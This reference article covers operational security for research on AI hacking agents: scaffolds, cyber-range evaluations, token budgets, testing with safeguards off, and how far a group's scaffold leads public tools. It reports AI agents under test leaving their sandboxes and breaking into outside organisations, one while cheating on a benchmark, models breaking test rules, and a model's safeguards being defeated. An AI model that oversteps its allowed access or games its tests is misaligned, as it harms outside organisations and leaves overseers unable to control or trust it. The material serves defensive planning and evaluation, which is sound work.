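# Operational security for AI hacking research: matching precautions to model capability and public tools

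## AI hacking projects and the case for matching precautions to risk

A hacking agent is an AI system that finds and exploits security flaws in computers, choosing its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early academic description of how a model that can call tools, read documents and call itself repeatedly can attack a website without human feedback.

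Some research groups build such agents to find out what AI can do before attackers do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skill of language models since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Other groups want to find flaws so that software owners can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave some organisations its Mythos Preview model for this purpose. The following month, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI cautioned that a surge in spending may explain the rise.

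Either way, the group ends up with a working attack tool. Operational security means the practices that keep a project's agents, tools and knowledge from causing harm outside the project. These practices take time and money, and they can make tests less realistic. An agent with no internet connection is safer to test, but researchers learn less about what an attacker with a connection could do. Each project therefore has to decide how much operational security it needs.

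### An agent from 2023

Timothée Chauvin built an early hacking agent in the summer of 2023 during MATS, an AI safety research programme. He connected GPT-4, then a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its user can wipe and restart. The machine ran Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. At each step, the scaffold (the program connecting the model to the machine) prompted GPT-4 to think and then write a command. It extracted the command from the reply, ran it and returned the output to the model.

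Chauvin kept the scaffold outside the virtual machine, so the agent could not read the scaffold's code or find itself among the running processes. He also read every command before it ran and could have stopped a dangerous one, though he found none.

The virtual machine served as a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine what an agent can affect. Outbound access, meaning the agent's ability to connect from the sandbox to other systems, is a separate choice, so a group can keep the sandbox intact and still give the agent unrestricted internet access.

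Chauvin tested GPT-4 on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Its exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, which the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. He picked seven rated "easy" out of about 300. GPT-4 solved two of them at least once, but neither reliably, and Chauvin believes it was close to solving a third when he stopped the run by mistake. Faults in the scaffold were the most common cause of failure at that stage. He had also started building a web browser for the agent but ran out of time before it led to a success. Without it, the agent couldn't attempt most of the site's challenges. The one session he recorded on video cost $2.40.

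This agent posed little risk, but Chauvin expected effective and reliable hacking agents by about 2026, mostly because the models would improve. He also argued that developing good agents of any kind would lead to good hacking agents, since the same weaknesses (short memory, poor vision, silly mistakes) limited both. His forecast has held up well. By June 2026, Epoch AI rated Mythos Preview as perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding vulnerabilities.

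Testers have meanwhile moved from capture-the-flag challenges, which typically involve a single target, to harder exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to chain many steps into a complete attack. They have also removed some of the provider safeguards that ordinary users meet, which are the refusals, classifiers and account checks with which a developer limits a model's use for attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which AISI had the classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity, switched off to measure everything the models could do. It calls such configurations common practice. A testing group may therefore be running a more dangerous system than any customer can buy.

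### The 2024 rule

Chauvin wrote up his project in April 2024 and included a short note on operational security. Precautions in projects like his, he wrote, should scale with risk, and risk depends mostly on the capability of the best models and the capability of the best open-source scaffolding. He regarded monitoring, sandboxing and care in sharing methods and results as common sense already. Four further measures might become appropriate in the future:

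- keeping the scaffold's code from the agent, which his own set-up already did, though he thought it not yet necessary;
- splitting capabilities between agents, so that no single agent ever has the full set;
- not pushing too far ahead of the best open-source scaffold;
- growing wariness of states, which might involve themselves in a project or take it over.

Splitting abilities between agents makes sense because an attacker needs both to find a vulnerability and to develop an exploit for it, which Epoch AI treats as separate abilities. A group that studies each in a separate agent can learn about both without building one agent that has both. The drawback, as Chauvin saw, is that this moves the research away from end-to-end hacking, which cyber ranges are meant to measure.

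The rule contains no thresholds, and Chauvin did not explain how to measure either quantity or who should notice when one of them changes. Failure to respond to such a change has since contributed to problems at AISI, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and now concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI also names other causes, including faulty task instructions and the lack of monitoring built for the evaluation, so a timely review might not have prevented everything that happened. Still, if precautions are to scale with risk, someone has to review old decisions whenever a stronger model arrives.

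The half of the rule about open-source scaffolding is harder to interpret because it has two correct readings, which concern different harms. Better public scaffolds raise the risk by letting anyone, including research groups, assemble a stronger agent. But Chauvin's advice against pushing too far ahead treats the public scaffold as a baseline. On that reading, better scaffolds lower the risk because a group's own work adds less to what attackers already have.

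### Three routes to harm

A project's agent may access outsiders' systems without anyone intending it to, because it can do so in pursuit of a test goal. In 2026, agents under test reached real organisations several times. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of their own. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reported an announcement by India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, that models under test had read confidential records in Indian companies' live systems.

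Published work may also help attackers. The best-documented case is ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), which its developer put on GitHub on 26 July 2026. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers were using it within weeks. In October the security company CrowdStrike tied it to a breach at a South Korean finance company. The developer denied any involvement and closed the source, but by then other people controlled more than 12,000 forks (copies of the code). A month later the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 hosts with an ARTEX console open to the internet, or roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct (Infosecurity Magazine, *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, 2026). Other attackers used a similar framework,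 Cairn, to gain access to or data from 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted (Zorz, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, 2026).

A careful group may publish nothing, but thieves could still take its scaffold, its notes on unpatched flaws, or the credentials it uses to access a model. Chauvin's wariness of states is relevant to this risk. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft found attackers using ARTEX to steal keys to AI services, among other things. A key from a group that tests models with the classifiers off would presumably be worth more to attackers than an ordinary one.

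### What each route depends on

Chauvin did not match his two quantities to particular harms. The matching that follows is this reference's own analysis.

The harm an agent can do to outsiders depends on the absolute capability of the system the group is running, which means the model, scaffold and computing budget together, without any safeguards the group has removed. If an agent reads a company's records, the company is harmed just as much when the scaffold was free to download. In autumn 2026, a researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, of which thousands of copies were in circulation, when the agent left its test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes a platform for software developers. If the researcher ran ARTEX more or less as its developer had released it, the project was no more capable than what others could already run,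 but WorkOS was still breached.

Any agent with open outbound access can bother strangers, however limited its capability. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random webpages. Sending the tip took no hacking skill. Capability still determines how much damage an agent can do and how strong a barrier must be to contain it.

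Publishing a hacking tool helps attackers only to the extent that it outperforms the best one they could already download. This difference is called the scaffold lead, and it is measured by comparing the project's scaffold with the best public scaffold using the same model, tasks and budget. If the lead is zero, the release adds little to what attackers can already do, even if the tool looks alarming by itself.

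ARTEX is a less clear test of this claim than it seems. According to Help Net Security, Google's threat researchers group it with Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike, open-source frameworks that extortion gangs and espionage groups also use. The researchers consider the current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective. Attackers who used ARTEX might therefore have done much the same damage with one of the others. But ARTEX may have been easier to run, an advantage that a comparison of success rates would miss. The case is better evidence that a release can reach attackers within weeks and that its developer cannot take it back. The release has also had a benefit, since WorkOS now tests its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

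A scaffold's lead over public ones also changes after release. A year later, users can plug in a stronger model than the one its developer had in mind. Provider safeguards restrain some of those users, but they do little to limit the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI found that these models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A scaffold that does little with today's open-weight models may do much more with next year's. But public scaffolds also improve, so a lead that looked worrying at release may be gone by the time the stronger model arrives.

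The risk of theft depends on both a project's absolute capability and its lead over public tools. Absolute capability determines how much harm a thief could do, and so how much effort a serious thief would put into the theft. The lead determines what the thief gains over a free download. A project with a large scaffold lead but a weak model is hardly worth stealing from. But a group with no scaffold lead may still have access to a frontier model without its classifiers, which nobody can download. An assessment of theft risk therefore has to compare models and access, as well as scaffolds, with what is public.

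Suppose a testing team runs a frontier model, with its classifiers off, on a scaffold it downloaded last week. A tool-building team has spent a year on a scaffold that doubles the success rate of publicly available models, and it tests the scaffold only on single practice machines with no outbound access. Assessing each route to harm separately shows that the two teams need different precautions. The testing team needs strict isolation, live monitoring and close control of its model access, but it has no reason to keep its scaffold secret. The tool-building team can contain its agent with ordinary care, but it should think hard before releasing any code. An assessment based only on the strength of the model would miss the risk of releasing the scaffold, and would assign all the caution to the testing team and hardly any to the tool-building team.

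Chauvin himself gave a reason to doubt that leads will matter for long. He expected better models to take over much of the work that scaffolds did in 2023, until a scaffold did little more than show the model pictures of a screen and pass on its clicks and keystrokes. If that happened, scaffolds would all perform about equally well, and nearly all the risk would come from the model. This had not clearly happened by late 2026, when Google's researchers were describing attackers shifting towards open-source frameworks with several agents, and potentially towards building their own harnesses. Attackers would have little reason to make that effort if any scaffold worked about as well.

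## Measuring how well the model can attack

A group can often look up how well its model can attack, because AISI and others publish test results for the leading models. But those results depend heavily on the set-up. If a group runs the same model for longer, or without its safeguards, the model may be much better at attacking than it was in the published tests. The group therefore has to know how the tests work, even if it runs few of them itself.

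### Single tasks

AISI's main suite has 96 short hacking tasks, many of them capture-the-flag challenges. Each tests particular skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four levels. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest, the expert level, usually need more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

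A success rate gives little idea of how much an agent could get done on its own. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the testers give each task a human completion time, run the model on all of them and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it came to 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to ration an agent's work.)

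In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one, so a group that reviews its precautions annually could miss a large increase. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

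Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, got a similar result from tests for which it recruited ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

The direction of these trends is more trustworthy than the exact figures. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its horizon is longer than the suite can measure. The trend before Mythos Preview holds up when AISI leaves out any single model, and the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

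An 80% threshold is also better for following trends than for planning precautions, because it doesn't show what an agent can do only occasionally. When a group runs an agent many times, containment depends more on the agent's best run than on its typical one. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into something on each run, and the runs are independent, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs and an 88% chance in twenty.

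### Simulated networks

Single tasks can't show whether an agent can keep an attack going across a network, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests of April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A group that looked only at model names would have missed this improvement.

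AISI then built harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results for one called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger defences and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for both Astra models, counting only completed runs, and no successes at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. A company's later models can therefore succeed every time on a hard range that an earlier one never solved, and the earlier score of zero gives little warning of this.

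The result should be discounted somewhat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

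That second remark matters more to a research group, because an agent with outbound access can reach badly defended companies and does not have to beat a well-defended one to do harm. A range with weak defences is therefore a fairly good guide to whether an agent could harm somebody, even though it is a poor guide to whether a bank is safe.

Most ranges also lack an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of 13 machines with and without one. With no defender, it took over 11 machines in a little over four hours. When another instance of Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker still won, but it needed about twelve hours and took over 6 machines. A different defending model, alias2-mini, hardly slowed the attacker down. These are single runs, however, and another undefended session also ended with only 6 machines taken over,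 so it is hard to say how much the Opus 4.6 defender achieved.

Few groups could build anything like AISI's ranges. As an alternative, *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that automatically joins individual vulnerable systems into networks, and 1,148 working range instances made with it. These ranges can test whether a model gets any further after its first break-in, which is where the models in that study tended to struggle. Because they use only publicly disclosed flaws, some of which may have been in the model's training data, they don't show whether it would find a new one.

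### The effect of the token budget

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its trend so that it can compare models over the years. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Research projects and attackers have no reason to keep to this limit.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, measured how larger token budgets affect models' success at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones.

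The likely reason is that long tasks take more work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person ten times as long, the agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

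Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend in time horizon about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. A group that tests its agent with a small token budget and then gives its project a large one could therefore underestimate the agent's time horizon sevenfold. It would also underestimate how much the next model will improve.

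Even a score that stops rising may not show the model's limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve can come from the test's rules. For example, an agent that can't keep track of its earlier work will get little out of extra tokens. AISI gave its agents a tool that compressed their history so they could carry on longer.

Proper testing is not very expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. Ten full-length runs of "The Last Ones" with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, at AISI's figure of $85 a run. Newer models and harder ranges cost more. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, though GPT-6.2 Astra's cost only $168.

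### Testing with safeguards on or off

Provider safeguards also lower scores, because a refused task looks the same as a failed one unless someone reads the record of the run. AISI had them disabled for Zero Energy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested American models without safeguards, in a joint assessment with AISI (CAISI, 2026).

A group should test its model the way it plans to run it. If it has permission to switch the safeguards off, a test with them on is close to useless. If it will leave them on, it can reasonably count them as some protection against accidents, but it should not rely on them to stop a thief. AISI took six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request it tested, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Still, a score from a model that refuses requests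 does not show what someone else could do with the same model and the group's scaffold.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Some groups use open-weight models, which are cheaper, instead of frontier models. In July 2026, AISI tested whether open-weight models are also much safer to experiment with. It found closed models that scored about as well as the leading open ones and counted the months between their release dates.

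GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, came out in June 2026. In AISI's tests, it matched Opus 4.6, from February, on single tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on ranges. These results put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. Barry's later comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on an index compiled by Epoch AI, so there is no clear sign that the gap has kept shrinking.

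The lag also depends on what is measured. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, only about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. But it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 managed to run code of its choice in none of the 41 tasks. The best models did so in 20 on average, according to CAISI.

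Other tests show a smaller gap. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, adds that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. A group could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model, so a comparison at equal token budgets can overstate the closed model's advantage.

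Because of the lag, a group that uses open-weight models has a system roughly as capable as the world's best were about six months earlier, with few or no provider safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests. Precautions that are too weak for frontier models will probably be too weak for open-weight models about six months later. The lag gives a group some time to prepare and to learn from other people's experience, but AISI warns that the lag does not predict when open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

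### Whether the scores gave enough warning

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that this should not have surprised anyone who had followed the published tests. The agents had to combine at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Several benchmarks had already shown frontier models finding flaws in real software and turning them into working attacks, and AISI's ranges had shown that the models could take over a network step by step. Irregular had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software during a test. Epoch AI accepts that the details were hard to predict, and claims only that models with their safeguards disabled could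 be expected to manage an attack of this kind.

Although Epoch AI made its argument after the attack, much of the evidence was public earlier, so the argument does not depend entirely on hindsight. In March, AISI published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In May, it reported that Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's ranges, and in June, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on that model. A group that read all this by early summer had good reason to stop assuming that its agent could not find an unknown flaw in its sandbox.

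It probably would not have known from the scores alone to change its precautions, because they measured ability, not whether a model would attack something outside its task. The best figures on that question came too late, in a study of cheating that AISI published on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder, all five models AISI tested broke the rules of security tests, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. These figures cover many kinds of shortcuts, so they are not estimates of how often a model would attack an outside company.

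A cautious reader could also have found the reports reassuring. In April AISI had written that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, and a reader might have counted Hugging Face among them. The more capable, unreleased model that took part in the attack had no published score, and only OpenAI could have measured it beforehand.

AISI's own record is the best evidence that scores are not enough. It had produced many scores but was slow to revisit its decision to give agents open internet access. Epoch AI seems right that the ability was foreseeable. But the scores were not linked to any decision, for example by a rule that an agent that finishes a range loses internet access until someone has reviewed the set-up.

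### A testing procedure

None of these sources sets out a full procedure for a small group, but their results support one. The group should complete it before giving the agent any outbound access, because a dangerous agent could use that access to do harm during the test. The scaffold may need a connection to the provider's model, but the sandbox where the agent's commands run does not. AISI's incident happened during a capability test, a comparison of two ranges with seven models, in which the agents had internet access.

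1. Write down the system that the project will run, including the exact model version, the scaffold, the largest token budget and the state of the safeguards. Test that system or a stronger one.
2. Run a set of single tasks with five attempts at each. A limit of 2.5 million tokens allows a comparison with AISI's trend, and a limit of 50 million gives a better estimate of what the agent can do. If the project will use more than that, so should the test.
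3. Run at least one range with ten attempts and 100 million tokens per attempt, as AISI does. Record how far the best attempt got as well as the average.
4. Plot success against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising at the end, treat the result as a minimum and raise the limit, or plan for a stronger agent than the one measured.
5. Read the records of the runs. A refusal or a software crash leaves the agent's ability unknown. A flag won by breaking the rules does not count as a normal solution, but it is a warning about how the agent may behave later.

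The group should repeat the whole procedure for each new model and each new checkpoint, because Mythos Preview improved so much between two checkpoints. Some results may fall, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If the only change is a budget larger than the group has tested, it can save money by repeating just the tasks and ranges that the agent failed. If the safeguards are removed, the group should repeat those failed tasks and ranges, along with anything the model refused. A major change to the scaffold also calls for a new run, because a better scaffold can raise the results.

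A group that cannot afford extensive testing can start from published results for the same model, as long as the testers used a large budget and had the safeguards off. If the group's own smaller test gives a lower score, it should plan around the published one, because a capable agent can fail a test for many reasons, including a small budget or a badly built scaffold, but an agent is unlikely to finish a 32-step attack by luck.

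More testing may not help much with the strongest models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A small group is unlikely to build a harder test, and if its agent passes every available one, the group has no grounds to relax its precautions. It would do better to assume that the agent can break into an ordinary company's network, and to spend its money on containment rather than more tests.

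## Measuring what the scaffold adds to publicly available tools

To learn how much of an agent's ability comes from the group's own software, the group has to measure its scaffold lead, the margin over the best public scaffold under equal conditions. A test of the whole agent can't show this. Published comparisons suggest this lead is usually modest on short tasks when the model is strong. It can be much larger with weaker models, and probably on long attacks.

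### What a scaffold does for the model

Some scaffolds write commands for the model as well as running them. Incalmo, a toolkit built by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, translates a model's attack plan into the specific commands needed to carry it out. With this help, models with no special security training succeeded in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded on a minority of its test networks with only standard open-source tools, so the newer model could do some of the toolkit's work itself.

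Scaffolds also manage memory, because a long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small scaffold in which a planner keeps a list of tasks and hands each one to a fresh executor. The executor reports back when it has finished, and the scaffold then discards it so that old output doesn't pile up. Other scaffolds push the model to abandon dead ends, or to prove that an attack worked before claiming success. Some divide these jobs among several agents.

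Strong models need less of this help. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source hacking scaffolds with the same DeepSeek model on challenges from XBOW, a benchmark of web-hacking tasks. Three of the top six scaffolds on easy and medium tasks used a single agent. Giving one scaffold more tools made little difference, because the model wrote its own Python scripts when it lacked a specialised tool. This worked less well on hard tasks.

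Some additions made performance worse. One scaffold, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83 with its library of hacking knowledge and 90 without it. Judging from the logs, such libraries often supplied material that didn't fit the target and sent the agent in the wrong direction. Good memory management, however, still clearly helped.

### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding assistants, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with only simple instructions. The assistants scored 72 and 69, better than most of the 13 specialised scaffolds.

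In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) made a similar comparison with stronger models. They ran OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, without security-specific additions, on all 104 XBOW challenges and compared its results with the published scores of two specialised scaffolds.

| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Specialised scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
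| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | no matching result | – |

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25 points, far more than either specialised scaffold did. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit, but that explains only part of the gain, since it solved 89 of the challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 each.

The fall from 9.6 points to 5.2 is weaker evidence that scaffolds are becoming unnecessary, because the two gains come from different scaffolds and the better model left less room for improvement. MAPTA's gain equaled 29% of the challenges that Codex failed with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's gain equaled 26% of those that Codex failed with GPT-5.2. By that measure, the two scaffolds contributed about the same. With GPT-5.5, no scaffold could add more than 7.7 points, so XBOW is a poor test of whether scaffolds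 still matter for the newest models.

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, found much larger differences. They ran five scaffolds with one model, alias2-mini, on 33 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The weakest scaffold, CAI, solved 7, and the strongest two, built around Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 each. When four of the scaffolds worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19. The researchers chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would have solved the easier challenges with any scaffold and hidden the differences. Their employer makes both the model and CAI, but this doesn't seem to have favoured CAI, which came last. CAI also had a strict limit on spending and steps, which may have held it back.

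Weaker models may gain more from a good scaffold. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a finding by AISLE, a security company, that small open-weight models with well-built scaffolds can match frontier models on some hacking tasks.

The choice of scaffold also affects results in ordinary programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of coding problems with one scaffold and 38.8% with another, but complicated scaffolds were not reliably better than simple ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that success rises with a scaffold's complexity at first and then levels off.

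Most of this evidence concerns short tasks. According to *Mako* (2026), only 8 of XBOW's 104 challenges have the top difficulty rating, and each challenge runs separately. Happe and Cito tried a minimal coding scaffold on a practice company network. It broke in but got no further, whereas Cochise took over all three sections of the network in 3 of 5 runs with each of two models. Cochise has only 630 lines of code, so what the minimal scaffold lacked was probably not hard to build. The researchers caution that the failure involved one scaffold and one model, and they expect any given task to need less scaffolding as models improve.

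A group testing a frontier model on short tasks should therefore expect its scaffold to add little, and should be suspicious if it measures a large lead over public tools. For attacks across a network, there is too little evidence to assume that a scaffold adds either a little or a lot.

### How much a small budget can add

Anyone who downloads a scaffold can improve it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could get without expert help or a stronger model. The researchers limited themselves to 8 hours of computing, costing less than $36, on an H100, a chip used to run AI models.

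Their agent combined an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, with a public scaffold from New York University. They tested it on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises from a contest for high-school students, and kept 36 tasks aside for the final test. The agent solved 58% of these on a single attempt. The researchers then tried five ways of improving it:

- **Repeated attempts.** The agent starts the task again after a failure. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts per task.
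- **More steps per attempt.** Raising the limit from 20 steps to 40 helped, but going beyond 40 did not.
- **Rewritten instructions.** After each failure, the same model reads the record of the run and writes advice for the next attempt.
- **Self-training.** The researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs.
- **A redesigned workflow.** The model rewrites the part of the scaffold that decides how the agent plans and uses its tools, and the researchers keep the version that does best on practice tasks.

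Rewriting the instructions worked best, ahead of trying again. It improved on the original success rate by more than 40%, so the agent solved at least 81% of the tasks. Self-training and workflow redesign used up most of the budget before the final test began.

Much of the improvement came from having more attempts. Wei and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts from a larger number of recorded runs. If *c* of an agent's *n* runs succeeded, the chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance with one attempt and an 84% chance with five. An attacker who can keep trying will succeed more often, even though the agent is no better at hacking.

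Attackers can work on a copied program file as often as they like, but a live login page may lock them out after a few failures. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues counted only single attempts, and the gains were smaller. The improvement may also differ for a frontier model on harder tasks. Still, the experiment shows that a person with a public scaffold and very little money can do noticeably better than the scaffold's published score. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes the risk from a model as a bubble around its measured ability, and the bubble grows with the attacker's freedom to modify the agent.

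A group should therefore compare its scaffold with both existing public tools and what an outsider could cheaply build from public parts. If the group's main improvement is a loop that rewrites instructions after a failure, its lead over outsiders is close to zero even if no public tool has that feature, because Wei and colleagues have published the method and it costs a few dollars to run.

The allowance for cheap improvements needs a limit. Otherwise, the public baseline would include anything a skilled team could build in a year, and no project would ever have a lead. One week of a competent programmer's time and a few hundred dollars of computing seems reasonable, though no study has established the right limit. The limit will have to rise over time because models are getting better at improving scaffolds. A language model did most of the work on one scaffold that Mayoral-Vilches and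 colleagues tested, rewriting it repeatedly and keeping each version that scored higher. That scaffold solved 10 of the 33 challenges.

### The strongest public scaffolds

The table lists some of the strongest openly available agents of 2025 and 2026. It draws on one more source, the survey *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which gives results for D-CIPHER, a multi-agent system.

| Scaffold | Published result | Source |
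|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER | 22% on NYU CTF, 22.5% on Cybench, 44% on Hack The Box challenges | *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* |
| MAPTA | 76.9% on XBOW with GPT-5 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| PentestGPT V2 | 85% on XBOW with GPT-5.2, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 on selected XBOW challenges with DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, 90 without its knowledge library | Peng and colleagues |
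| Cochise | all three sections of a practice network in 3 of 5 runs, with Gemini 3 Flash and with Claude Opus 4.7 | Happe and Cito |
| Codex, a general coding assistant | 92.3% on XBOW with GPT-5.5 | Dhakal and colleagues |

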